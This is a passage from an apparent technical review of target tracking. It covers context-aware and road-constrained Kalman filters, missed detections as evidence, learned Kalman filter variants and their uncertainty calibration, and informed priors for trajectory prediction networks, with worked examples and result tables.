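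Snidaro's survey describes similar methods for ships and aircraft. A deep-draught ship in a shallow channel has to stay where the water is deep enough, and a tracker can calculate the depth from a chart and a tide table. One ship tracker divides the sea into a grid and gives each cell a value based on depth, marked channels and restricted areas. These values push the predicted velocity towards some cells and away from others. Aircraft follow air routes and change flight mode near waypoints but not exactly at them, so the tracker has to treat the turning point as uncertain.

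### Switching between motion models

A target that sometimes drives straight and sometimes turns needs more than one motion model. An interacting multiple model (IMM) filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, one for each model, and keeps a probability $\mu_i$ for model $i$. With context included, the update is

$$\mu_i^- = \sum_j \pi_{ji}\,\mu_j, \qquad \mu_i \propto \Lambda_i\,\Gamma_i\,\mu_i^- ,$$

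where $\pi_{ji}$ is the probability of switching from model $j$ to model $i$, $\Lambda_i$ is the likelihood of the latest measurement under model $i$, and $\Gamma_i$ is the likelihood of the context. An ordinary IMM filter has no $\Gamma_i$ and keeps the switching probabilities fixed.

Suppose a car is driving straight, with a 95% chance of continuing and a 2.5% chance each of starting a left or right turn. A context source then indicates a left turn. The source gives this signal 80% of the time when the car is turning left and 10% of the time otherwise. The signal raises the probability of a left turn from 2.5% to 17% before any new position reading arrives, so the filter can follow the turn sooner.

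Context also changes the uncertainty, because the filter's overall covariance includes the disagreement between models:

$$P = \sum_i \mu_i\bigl[P_i + (x_i - x)(x_i - x)^\top\bigr] .$$

Suppose the "straight" and "turn" models each have a variance of 25 m² and predict positions 10 m apart. If both are equally likely, the overall variance is 50 m². If context makes "straight" 95% likely, the variance falls to 30 m². The expected normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is then 3.9 instead of 1 when the car turns, and 0.85 when it drives straight. The average is 1 if the car drives straight in 95% of such cases, so the smaller variance is justified only if the stated probability is accurate.

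Vaci, Mari and colleagues (2026), in *Context and intent enhanced target tracking*, built a filter of this kind for vehicles seen from the air. The context consists of events at junctions, where a vehicle turns left, turns right or drives straight on. A hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations, converts these events into a probable manoeuvre. The filter uses this manoeuvre to update its model probabilities and switching probabilities. It also compares the manoeuvre with its own estimate over the last five steps, and gives the context less weight if the two have often disagreed.

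Vaci and colleagues chose to adjust probabilities because they expect hard constraints to make a tracker more vulnerable to wrong predictions of a driver's intent. They compared four filters in two simulated scenarios, with 600 runs of each and position readings that had a standard deviation of 10 m. In the first, the target switched between motion models at random. In the second, it followed patterns of behaviour at junctions. The average position errors (root mean square, in metres) were:

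| Filter | Random switching | Junction patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Single Kalman filter | 4.77 | 4.87 |
| IMM, fixed switching probabilities | 2.43 | 2.97 |
| IMM, adaptive, without context | 2.24 | 2.82 |
| IMM, adaptive, with context | 2.07 | 2.63 |

The full method reduced the error by 15% and 11% compared with fixed switching probabilities. About half of that gain came from adapting the probabilities to the measurements, which requires no context. Adding context to the adaptive filter reduced the error by 8% and 7%. It also raised the computing time per update from 2.7 to 15.7 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for live tracking.

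These results show the value of context that is incomplete but essentially right. Vaci and colleagues left out a random share of the context observations in each run, and the advantage shrank in proportion to the share left out. (Their article gives 50–99% as the share available in one place and as the share missing in another.) In the second scenario, the hidden Markov model also generated the vehicle's behaviour, so the filter had a suitable model of the driver. Vaci and colleagues did not test misleading context, and they measured position error but not NEES or coverage.

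### Missing detections as evidence

A radar scan that doesn't detect a target can still carry information about it. If $P_D(x)$ is the probability of detecting a target in state $x$, a missed detection changes the probabilities to

$$p(x \mid \text{no detection}) \propto \bigl(1 - P_D(x)\bigr)\,p(x) .$$

When a radar fails to detect a target, states in which it would probably have seen the target become less likely, and states in which the target would have been hidden become more likely. Koch (2007), in *On exploiting 'negative' sensor evidence for target tracking and sensor data fusion*, calls this kind of information "negative" sensor evidence.

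To find moving vehicles, an airborne radar has to remove the much stronger echoes from the ground. *Exploiting Doppler Blind Zone Information for Ground Moving Target Tracking* (Mertens, Koch and Kirubarajan) explains that this processing can also hide slow targets, in what engineers call the Doppler blind zone. Only speed towards or away from the radar matters, so a vehicle can disappear by stopping or by driving at right angles to the line of sight. *A methodology for incorporating the Doppler blind zone in target tracking algorithms* (Clark, Kountouriotis and Vinter, 2008) points out that a missed detection therefore gives information about the target's motion.

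Suppose there is a 10% chance that a vehicle has just stopped at a junction. The radar detects the vehicle 90% of the time if it is moving and never if it has stopped. After one missed detection, the probability that it has stopped is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or 53%. After two, it is 92%. A tracker that ignored the missed detections would keep moving its estimate down the road, and could lose the vehicle when it set off again.

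Terrain data can keep a tracking filter from becoming falsely confident that a vehicle has stopped when the radar fails to detect it. If the map shows a hill between the radar and the road, the detection probability is zero whether or not the vehicle is moving, so the probability that it has stopped stays at 10%. If the map omits the hill, the filter raises that probability to 92%, even though the missed detection carries no information.

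Ulmke, Erdinc and Willett added a state-dependent detection probability and digital road maps to a filter that tracks several targets. The detection model made the estimated number of targets more stable when some were in or near the blind zone. The road maps made the tracks more precise and the estimates of the number of targets faster and more reliable.

### Roads as measurements and as hard constraints

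A road map can enter the correction step as if it were a second sensor. The filter picks a road, takes the nearest point on it as a measurement, and assigns that measurement a covariance. In coordinates aligned with the road, this is

$$V = \begin{bmatrix} \sigma_\parallel^2 & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma_\perp^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ is the standard deviation along the road and $\sigma_\perp$ the one across it. A road gives good information about the sideways position and little about how far along it the vehicle has driven, so $\sigma_\perp$ is usually small and $\sigma_\parallel$ large. The value of $\sigma_\perp$ has to cover the width of the road, errors in the map and the chance that the vehicle is somewhere else.

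A hard constraint makes no such allowance. *Tracking Ground Targets with a Road Constraint Using a GMPHD Filter*, for instance, requires the target to be on the centre line of a road segment and to move parallel to it. Snidaro's survey distinguishes methods that correct the output of an ordinary tracker from methods that use the road inside the tracker. With the second approach, the road also affects later predictions, so correct information continues to help, but a wrong choice of road can carry over to the next step.

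Ulmke and Koch (2006), in *Road-map assisted ground moving target tracking*, developed a Bayesian method for using road maps in tracking that suits winding roads and radar data with many targets and false echoes. The main practical difficulty is errors in the map. Murphy, Pao and Yuen (2018), in *Map matching when the map is wrong*, list missing roads, missing parking lots and wrong one-way directions among the faults that prevent standard methods from reconstructing a vehicle's path.

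### A vehicle in a car park

Suppose satellite positioning has a standard deviation of 20 m across the road, and the filter gives the road measurement a standard deviation of 5 m. The fused variance is

$$\frac{400 \times 25}{400 + 25} = 23.5 ,$$

so the standard deviation is 4.9 m. If the vehicle is on the road and both figures are accurate, this is a fourfold improvement and the filter remains calibrated.

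Now suppose the vehicle is in an unmapped car park 30 m from the road, and the satellite fix is exactly right. The gain is 400/425 = 0.94, so the road measurement pulls the estimate 28 m away from the true position. The filter's standard deviation is still 4.9 m. NEES is 28.2²/23.5, or about 34, compared with an expected value of 1.

The usual consistency check compares the squared innovation with its expected variance and raises an alarm above 3.84, a value that only 5% of readings should exceed if the assumptions are right. Here the result is 30²/425 = 2.1, so there is no alarm. A disagreement of 30 m is not very surprising when the satellite error alone has a standard deviation of 20 m. The same calculation for other distances gives:

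| Distance from the road | Error of the estimate | NEES | Consistency check | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9 m | 4 | 0.2 | No |
| 20 m | 19 m | 15 | 0.9 | No |
| 30 m | 28 m | 34 | 2.1 | No |
| 40 m | 38 m | 60 | 3.8 | No |
| 50 m | 47 m | 94 | 5.9 | Yes |

If $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the satellite fix, $\sigma_r$ that of the road measurement and $d$ the distance from the road, then

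$$\text{NEES} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_r^2} \times \frac{d^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_r^2} .$$

The first factor is 16 in this example, and the second is the result of the consistency check. The first factor grows as the satellite signal gets worse, so the check is weakest where a driver most needs the map.

With a hard constraint, the estimate would be 30 m from the truth, the reported variance across the road would be zero, and the check would still give only 2.25. With a road standard deviation of 20 m, the estimate would be 15 m off and NEES would be 1.1. But the fused standard deviation would be 14 m everywhere, which loses most of the map's benefit on ordinary roads. Some trackers avoid this choice by keeping an off-road motion model available.

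Repeating the road measurement makes the overconfidence worse. If the vehicle stays parked for ten seconds and the filter combines ten correct satellite fixes with ten road measurements, treating the vehicle as stationary and all twenty measurements as independent, the reported standard deviation falls to 1.5 m. The error remains 28 m, and NEES rises to about 340. The filter has counted the same wrong information ten times, much like the laser-scanner filters that Rønning and colleagues tested.

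An average position error can hide all this. Suppose vehicles spend 20% of their time in such car parks and the rest on the road. The road measurement then reduces the root-mean-square error from 20 m to 13 m, but the average NEES is 7.6 and the NLL rises from 4.4 to 6.3 nats per estimate. The road measurement lowers the mean squared error as long as vehicles spend less than 49% of their time in car parks, but it lowers the NLL only if they spend less than 9% of their time there.

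### A graph network that selects the road

Van Gorp, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Augmented Kalman Filters for Road Network assisted GNSS positioning*, used a neural network to choose the road and its variance. In dense cities, buildings block or reflect satellite signals, and position errors can reach 20 m or more, so several roads may be close to the estimated position. A Kalman filter represents its estimate with a single peak, so it has to select one road.

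They used recorded drives from four cities in different countries, with accurate reference positions, and took the roads from OpenStreetMap. They divided longer roads into segments of up to 25 m and normally considered the segments within 50 m of the estimated position. They split the data into three groups with no regional overlap and tested on each group after training on the other two, so all results come from regions outside the training data.

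Two baselines used no map. The first computed a least-squares position separately at each moment, and the second was a Kalman filter using satellite data alone. Two others added road measurements to the Kalman filter. One selected the nearest road segment, and the other used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of segments given their distance, direction and connections. Both map-based baselines used fixed road variances, chosen to minimise large errors on the training data.

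The new method uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected road segments, together with a memory of earlier filter states. Its inputs include road type, speed limit, one-way status and the filter's own position uncertainty. During training, it learned to reproduce the choices of an "oracle", a version of the Viterbi algorithm that also sees later positions. A second output gives the road variances along and across the road at each moment. Van Gorp and colleagues trained this output to reduce the squared error of the filter's final position. (Other researchers train networks to set the filter's gain or noise levels directly.)

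| Method | Median error | 95th-percentile error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no map | 20.4 m | 116.0 m |
| Kalman filter, no map | 10.8 m | 77.2 m |
| Kalman filter, nearest road | 8.0 m | 68.9 m |
| Kalman filter, Viterbi | 8.0 m | 68.3 m |
| Kalman filter, graph network | 8.7 m | 55.0 m |
| Kalman filter, oracle | 3.7 m | 11.4 m |

The network cut the 95th-percentile error by 29% compared with satellite data alone. The two simple road methods cut it by 11–12%, so the network's error was 19% lower than the Viterbi method's. Its median error was slightly higher than that of taking the nearest road. Van Gorp and colleagues consider this less important, because errors of around 60 m harm applications such as finding the right side of the street far more.

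To separate the two parts of the method, they replaced each with its simpler counterpart. The 95th-percentile errors were:

| Road selection | Fixed variance | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Viterbi | 68.3 m | 67.1 m |
| Graph network | 63.7 m | 55.0 m |

Learning the variance helped little when the Viterbi algorithm selected the road, but lowered the error by almost 9 m when the network did. That difference is somewhat uncertain, because the 63.7 m figure had a standard deviation of 9 m over ten training runs. Part of the gain may come from the limits on the fixed variances. The search capped the variance across the road at 10 m² (a standard deviation of 3.2 m), so the fixed versions could not represent much uncertainty about the choice of road.

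Other ablations tested the network's design and inputs. Removing its memory raised the 95th-percentile error from 55.0 to 56.9 m, and also removing the connections between roads raised it to 59.7 m. A network that received only road probabilities carried over from the previous step had an error of 72.8 m. Adding each road's distance and direction reduced this to 61.4 m, and adding road type and speed limit reduced it to 56.3 m. This suggests that both a road's shape and its written attributes help.

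The oracle treats the road as exact, with zero variance, and is by far the most accurate. So a hard constraint can work very well if the system almost always identifies the right road, although the oracle needs future positions to do this. Its median error was still 3.7 m, which Van Gorp and colleagues attribute to differences between the map and the actual roads, the use of centre lines instead of lanes, and occasional wrong choices of road.

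In one drive, the network did worse than satellite data alone. Noisy signals had moved the estimate away from the true route. The network then confidently selected a segment that matched the noisy direction but was not connected to the correct one, and the filter never recovered. In another drive, with several parallel roads, the estimate followed the wrong line at a constant offset. Van Gorp and colleagues suggest adding a motion sensor to measure the vehicle's heading and using maps that show individual lanes.

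They reported only horizontal errors and did not measure calibration with NEES, coverage or NLL. The training objective does not guarantee that the reported variance is right. In the car-park example, standard deviations of 10 m and 2.5 m would produce the same gain and position as 20 m and 5 m, and therefore the same squared position error, but the reported standard deviation would be half as large and NEES four times as high. The learned variance may therefore be a good weight for combining the road with the satellite data without being an accurate statement of error. Since the drives include reference positions, calculating coverage on the same data could show whether it is accurate.

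## Kalman filters with learned parts

A network trained only on position errors, like the one that selected roads, may give the wrong variance. This matters more when a network replaces part of the Kalman filter. The context here is a motion model that is only partly right, such as a constant-speed model for a drone that brakes and turns. Recent designs estimate their own errors much more accurately than classical filters with poorly chosen fixed settings. This advantage is smaller against a well-fitted classical filter, and almost all the evidence comes from familiar conditions.

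### KalmanNet and the missing covariance

A Kalman filter needs a motion model, a measurement model, and the noise covariances $Q$ and $R$. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) addresses the common case in which engineers know both models approximately but not the noise. The filter needs the covariances only to compute the gain $K$, so KalmanNet keeps the usual prediction and correction of the state and uses a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to supply $K$. The network's inputs are differences, such as the change between two successive measurements or the gap between a measurement and its prediction. Taking differences removes most of the predictable motion, so the inputs mainly reflect the noise.

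The training data are measurements paired with the true states. Training minimises the squared error of the final estimate, so nobody has to know the correct gain in advance. The network can also learn a gain that makes up for errors in the motion model.

KalmanNet no longer computes the covariance $P$. The gain alone is not enough to recover it because, as with the learned road variances, scaling the predicted and sensor variances by the same factor leaves the gain unchanged.

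If the sensor variance is known, it supplies the missing scale. For a single directly measured quantity, the final variance is

$$P = K R ,$$

or 0.2 × 100 = 20 in the earlier example of a car on a straight road. If the true sensor variance is 100 times the assumed one, the reported variance is 100 times too small. Dahan, Revach and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian KalmanNet*, worked out the general version for several dimensions. It requires an accurate measurement model and the correct $R$, and it gives variances only for quantities that the sensors measure. A position sensor provides no speed variance this way. Estimating the uncertainty therefore takes more prior knowledge than estimating the state.

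### Uncertainty from twenty sampled networks

Bayesian KalmanNet avoids these requirements by running many versions of the network. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, to create 20 versions from one set of trained weights. Each version computes its own gain and estimate $x^{(j)}$. The filter reports their average $\bar{x}$ and their spread:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\bigl(x^{(j)}-\bar{x}\bigr)\bigl(x^{(j)}-\bar{x}\bigr)^{\top} .$$

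This spread need not equal the error. Suppose all 20 versions start from the same prediction and their gains have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reading is 10 m from the prediction, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 m. If the reading equals the prediction, the estimates are all the same and the reported variance is zero, although the sensor is as noisy as before.

Dahan and colleagues therefore train the spread as well as the estimate. Their loss includes the absolute difference between each squared error and the corresponding reported variance. The weight of this term starts small and grows, so that the network learns to track first. On average, the absolute difference is smallest when the variance equals the median squared error, which is only 45% of the mean for normally distributed errors. Training toward the median may contribute to the slight overconfidence that Bayesian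 KalmanNet showed in several tests.

One test used a simulated pendulum whose measurement noise had 100 times the variance that the filters assumed. At one noise level, the results were as follows. (A drop of 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. A log NEES of 0 is ideal, and positive values indicate overconfidence.)

| Filter | Squared error | Log NEES |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter, no learning | 23.9 dB | 4.12 |
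| Split-KalmanNet, learned gain and predicted covariance | −7.6 dB | 1.25 |
| Recurrent Kalman network, no supplied motion model | −7.8 dB | 0.22 |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | −9.3 dB | −0.08 |

The network without a motion model came second in this test. When the process noise was wrong instead, its covariance for the pendulum was the most accurate of all. But it failed to track a simulated vehicle, which every filter with a motion model tracked reasonably well. Dahan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge makes good uncertainty estimates notably easier to obtain, which fits most of their tests but not the pendulum results.

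Sampling is also slow. Running the 20 versions one after another took 105 milliseconds in a simple linear test, compared with about 5 milliseconds for the ordinary KalmanNet. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay.

### How Unscented KalmanNet works

*Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, August 2026) instead keeps the filter's covariance calculation and trains two small networks to adjust it.

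The calculation starts with sigma points, a small set of states chosen to represent the current estimate and its uncertainty. For a state with $n$ dimensions, the filter picks $2n+1$ points, passes each through the motion model, and computes a new mean and covariance from the results. Suppose a car drives 10 m and its heading has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29°). The extended Kalman filter replaces the curved relation between heading and forward progress with a straight line and predicts 10 m of forward progress. Sigma points at ±0.5 radians give 8.8 m, which matches the exact average to one decimal place.

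A network called NoiseNet then sets the noise covariances at each step. Engineers supply baseline values, and the network can scale the variances by a factor of 0.1 to 50. It sets $Q$ before the prediction, using the previous estimate, its variance and the last innovation. It sets $R$ after the prediction, when the new measurement is also available.

The reported variance can therefore change when a reading is faulty. In the car example, a reading of 500 m would pull the basic filter's estimate 78 m forward and leave its variance at 20. If NoiseNet raised the sensor variance to its limit of 5,000, the estimate would move only 1.9 m and the variance would be 24.9.

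The other network, GainNet, adds a correction $\Delta K$ to the gain that the filter has calculated. It is there to offset errors in the motion model. Each entry of the correction can be no larger than a fixed multiple of the calculated gain's overall size. The reported covariance becomes

$$P = P_{\text{UKF}} + \Delta K\,S\,\Delta K^{\top},$$

where $P_{\text{UKF}}$ is the covariance without the correction and $S$ is the expected covariance of the innovation. If GainNet raised the gain in the car example from 0.2 to 0.3, the estimate would be 113 m instead of 112 m, and the variance 21.25 instead of 20. So this step can only increase the reported variance, even when the correction makes the estimate better. Any reduction has to come from NoiseNet. Ko and Shafieezadeh call the formula an approximation, because it ignores the fact that the correction itself depends on the measurement.

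Both networks start with no effect, so training begins with an ordinary unscented Kalman filter.

### Training for calibration

The loss combines the squared error of the estimate with a calibration term. For one component of the state, with error $e$ and reported variance $P$, the calibration term is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[c\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{cP}\right)+\log P\right].$$

When errors are small relative to $cP$, the bracket is close to $e^2/P + \log P$, the variable part of a normal distribution's NLL. If the mean squared error is 20, the simpler expression averages 10.7 for a reported variance of 2, 4.0 for 20, and 5.4 for 200. It is lowest when the reported variance equals the mean squared error. The constant $c$ limits the influence of extreme errors.

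One further term checks that the innovations have the expected size, and another discourages large gain corrections. Early in training, the squared error dominates. The software then compares the mean squared error with the mean reported variance after each pass through the data, and gives calibration more weight if they differ too much.

The calibration term checks each variance separately and does not directly train the correlations between errors. This gap matters because a covariance can have the right overall size but the wrong shape, as Rønning and colleagues showed for NEES. Ko and Shafieezadeh suggest a loss over the full covariance as future work.

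### Results in simulation and on drone flights

Ko and Shafieezadeh ran three simulations, each with 2,400 training and 300 test trajectories. In the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, the filters had the right noise levels but wrong parameters in the motion model. In a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring, the stiffness jumped by 40–70% without warning, and 5% of the measurements came from a much noisier distribution. In the radar simulation, an aircraft-like target made turns that the motion model did not include, and 10% of the readings had large extra errors.

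The root-mean-square errors were:

| Test | Unscented Kalman filter | KalmanNet | Bayesian KalmanNet | Unscented KalmanNet | Reduction from unscented Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz attractor | 2.672 | 1.445 | 1.446 | 1.344 | 49.7% |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.133 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 30.1% |
| Radar target (normalised) | 0.383 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.282 | 26.4% |
| Drone position (m) | 0.549 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.426 | 22.4% |
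| Drone velocity (m/s) | 0.408 | 0.297 | 0.285 | 0.268 | 34.3% |

The two older learned filters also achieved most of the improvement on the Lorenz attractor. Compared with Bayesian KalmanNet, the new design reduced the error by only 7% on the Lorenz attractor, 11% for drone position and 6% for drone velocity.

The radar test shows more clearly what the retained filter structure contributes. On ordinary readings, KalmanNet's position error was 53 m, against 74 m for Unscented KalmanNet. On faulty readings, KalmanNet's error rose to 355 m, while Unscented KalmanNet's was 93 m. Converting each radar reading into a position without a filter gave errors of 52 m and 355 m, so KalmanNet had in effect learned to follow the radar and ignore the motion model. Unscented KalmanNet was less accurate than the raw radar on ordinary readings, but its overall error was 76 m against 122 m.

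The drone test used 11 indoor flights of about 27 seconds each. The filters predicted motion from the drone's accelerometer and received a velocity reading twice a second, but no position readings. For each flight, Ko and Shafieezadeh trained on the other ten. They divided NEES by the number of dimensions, so the ideal value is 1:

| Filter | NEES per dimension | Coverage of 95% regions | Coverage of 99% regions |
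|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 20.34 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 3.31 | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 1.82 | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Unscented KalmanNet is somewhat overconfident, but its stated uncertainty regions are close to the correct size. In the simulations, its normalized estimation error squared (NEES) was also the closest to the ideal value, although the filter was moderately overconfident on the Duffing oscillator.

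Some of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. The unscented Kalman filter kept its initial noise settings, while the learned filters could adapt to the training flights. A classical filter with constant noise levels fitted to the same flights would have been a fairer comparison. The velocity figures also rely on a reference that Ko and Shafieezadeh derived by smoothing the recorded positions, because nobody had measured the true velocity.

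The method assumes that the measurement model is correct. A road measurement for a vehicle in an unmapped car park would violate that assumption, and NoiseNet would probably not have raised the variance, because the innovation in that example was unremarkable. The method also assumes that measurement noise is independent and has zero mean. The drone test fits this assumption poorly, because the velocity readings came from integrating the same accelerometer that drove the prediction, so any drift affects both.

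### Physical structure and the speed variance

Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, tested how much freedom a network should have. Their network adjusts the motion model and the process noise. It learns from position measurements alone, without the true states, by minimising the negative log-likelihood of each new measurement.

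They compared a flexible version with a structured one. The flexible version adjusts the velocity part of the motion model and the whole process covariance independently. The structured version has only two parameters per axis, one for how quickly the velocity decays or grows and one for the strength of random accelerations. It uses the laws of motion to calculate both the motion model and the covariance from these parameters.

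The test data were recorded indoor flights of three drones, with simulated measurement noise of 10 cm:

| Filter | Position error (cm) | Velocity error (cm/s) | Measurement NLL | NEES (ideal: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, noise fitted to training flights | 8.83 | 37.4 | 8.86 | 9.10 |
| Flexible version | 8.43 | 35.2 | 8.82 | 15.55 |
| Structured version | 8.30 | 33.8 | 8.81 | 6.60 |
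| Recurrent network without a motion model | 8.68 | 34.7 | – | – |

The two learned versions predicted the measurements almost equally well, but the flexible one was far more overconfident. Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. With a constant-velocity model and position-only measurements, one can add a constant to the reported speed variance at every step and change the process noise to compensate. The filter still produces the same estimates and measurement likelihood, so more position data can't be used to tell which speed variance is right. They prove that the structured model with constant parameters does not have this ambiguity, because the strength of the accelerations determines the noise in both position and speed.

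The flexible version's errors fit this explanation. Its NEES was 12.2 for velocity and 3.3 for position, where the ideal value is 3 for both. Lee and colleagues caution that the proof covers constant parameters, whereas their network changes them over time. They also note that such an ambiguity allows miscalibration but does not make it inevitable.

The fitted Kalman filter has an NEES of 9.10, or about 1.5 per dimension, compared with about 20 for the classical filter in the Unscented KalmanNet drone test. The two tests used different data, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary fitting can prevent much of the extreme overconfidence.

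In separate simulations with 4 to 256 one-minute training flights per drone, the structured version had a lower error than the fitted Kalman filter with every amount of training data. Its advantage over the flexible version was largest with few flights. With the most data, the recurrent network without a motion model had the lowest error, though it reported no variance. Physical knowledge therefore helped accuracy most when data were scarce.

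### Target type, motion and pose in the Mercedes-Benz filter

A 2024 evaluation on real automotive radar data found KalmanNet less accurate and less stable than a classical filter. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, April 2026) presents a version developed at Mercedes-Benz to address these problems. It has separate network modules for camera, lidar and radar, because each sensor makes different errors. It also restores the covariance by carrying the earlier covariance forward with the known motion model and using a network to supply the part due to new noise. The training loss includes the NLL of both the estimation error and the innovation.

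An additional network receives 27 numbers that describe the target's type, its motion category (stationary, in the same lane or crossing), and its position and orientation relative to the car. It uses these to scale and shift the signals inside the filter's other networks, so the filter can treat a parked lorry and a crossing cyclist differently. These inputs are only partly context, because the filter derives the motion category from position and velocity.

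Mehrfard and colleagues tested the filter on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and View-of-Delft. They compared it with a version that lacks the additional network and with two classical filters. (The tables call that version "KNet Base", but the text attributes its figures to the new model, and the original KalmanNet has no covariance to score.) The consistency figures give the share of cases in which NEES fell inside a range that should contain 90% of them:

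| Measure | Dataset | Learned, no context network | Learned, with context network | Adaptive Kalman filter | Unscented Kalman tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forward position error | nuScenes | 2.27 m | 2.13 m | 6.38 m | 4.35 m |
| Median forward position error | nuScenes | 0.25 m | 0.26 m | 0.38 m | 0.26 m |
| Mean forward position error | View-of-Delft | 0.29 m | 0.27 m | 1.20 m | 0.74 m |
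| Position consistency | nuScenes | 55.8% | 60.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Position consistency | View-of-Delft | 77.0% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 45.3% |
| Velocity consistency | nuScenes | 51.2% | 47.4% | 39.5% | 48.4% |
| Velocity consistency | View-of-Delft | 68.3% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

The tables show that the learned filters estimated position more accurately than the classical filters on both datasets, although the abstract reports only a narrower gap. This is weak evidence that the learned filters are better, because Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune the classical filters intensively. The median errors on nuScenes also show that the unscented tracker was just as accurate in a typical case, and the learned filters' advantage came from fewer or smaller large errors. On View-of-Delft, the unscented tracker was better at estimating sideways velocity, with a mean error of 0.34 m/s against 0.57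 m/s for the filter with context.

Adding the context network reduced the mean position errors by about 6–9%, but it improved consistency in only one of the four comparisons. On View-of-Delft, the median position NEES fell from 0.58 to 0.20, further below the roughly 1.3 expected of a calibrated filter, which means the reported position errors were too large. On nuScenes, the filter with context was underconfident in typical cases and overconfident in a minority. Its median NEES was 0.44, but its mean was 4.5 even with the highest 5% of values left out, compared with about 1.7 for a calibrated filter.

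### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

None of the four studies that measured calibration clearly tested conditions unlike the training data. Dahan and colleagues gave their filters wrong noise levels or a wrong motion model, so the filters' assumptions did not match the data, but the test data did not clearly differ from the training data. Ko and Shafieezadeh drew their simulated training and test trajectories from the same generators, so sudden changes in stiffness also occurred in training. For their drone test, they held out whole flights from one indoor dataset. Lee and colleagues tested on held-out flights of the drones used in training, and Mehrfard and colleagues tested on held-out parts of their training datasets.

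Unscented KalmanNet's built-in limits would restrain some failures in a new setting, but they do not guarantee calibration. NoiseNet could still cut the assumed noise variances to a tenth of their baseline, which would reduce the standard deviations by more than two thirds. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, so training the Mercedes-Benz filter in one city and testing it in the other would show whether its context network helps or harms calibration in an unfamiliar place.

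## Turning knowledge into a prior on a network's weights

Engineers can enter what they know into a tracking filter through its motion model and noise settings, but a neural network that predicts a car's path has only its weights, often millions of them. In Bayesian statistics, knowledge about the weights belongs in the prior, but nobody knows how to write a rule of the road as a distribution over weights. Researchers have instead trained priors on examples of the rule or defined them over the network's outputs. Such priors help most when data are scarce. However, most of the evidence comes from likelihood scores, and only a few tests measured calibration separately.

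### Why nobody can write the prior by hand

The usual prior treats every weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution centered on zero. It mildly favors small weights and contains no information about roads.

A more informative prior is hard to write because a single weight has no meaning of its own. Take a tiny network with one hidden unit,

$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\,w x) .$$

Doubling $w$ and halving $a$ leaves every output unchanged, so a belief that $w$ is close to 2 implies nothing about $f$ without a belief about $a$. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged, and 100 units can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) notes that in modern networks, many different weight settings produce essentially the same predictor.

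"Vehicles usually stay on the road" is a statement about a network's outputs. For any given weights, engineers can check it by running the network on a few thousand scenes and counting how often the predicted path leaves the road. But they have no formula for finding the weights that satisfy the statement. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, call this "fiendishly difficult", and *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimates, calls it virtually impossible.

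The default prior isn't neutral either. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points out that in deep networks, functions drawn from this prior tend to be horizontal lines. A path predictor that behaved this way would give much the same forecast for any map.

### Training on labels from the map

In *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022) first train the network on labels derived from a map. They then use the resulting distribution over weights as the prior for learning from real trajectories.

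Their base model, CoverNet, receives an image of the scene from above, which shows the map and the surrounding vehicles, along with the current state of the vehicle of interest. It assigns probabilities to a fixed list of candidate paths for the next six seconds. For the nuScenes driving dataset, the main list has 415 candidates. The network learns two tasks with the same images and candidates:

- In the knowledge task, software marks every candidate that lies entirely within the drivable area as correct. Many candidates can be correct in one scene, so the network gives each its own yes-or-no probability.
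- In the observation task, only the candidate closest to the path that the vehicle actually took is correct, and the probabilities sum to one.

The first task needs no human labelling, because the map already marks the drivable area. Training starts from the usual uninformative prior $\pi_0(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$, and each task updates the distribution that the previous task left:

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_i) \propto p(D_i \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}) .$$

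With map labels $D_K$ and observed paths $D_O$, this becomes two steps:

$$\pi_K(\theta) \propto p(D_K \mid \theta)\,\pi_0(\theta), \qquad p(\theta \mid D_K, D_O) \propto p(D_O \mid \theta)\,\pi_K(\theta) .$$

The resulting constraint is soft, so weights that often predict paths across a lawn become improbable, but enough observed paths can make them probable again. Schlauch and colleagues wanted this flexibility because drivers do break rules. The list of candidate paths is also coarse, so the candidate closest to a legal path may itself leave the road. A network that only predicted paths within the drivable area would therefore get some cases wrong.

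### The penalty and the Gaussian-process last layer

Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024), in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, approximate $\pi_K$ by a normal distribution. Its mean $\theta_K^*$ is the best set of weights after the knowledge task, and its precision matrix $\Lambda_K$ is the inverse of its covariance. Training on the observed paths then minimises

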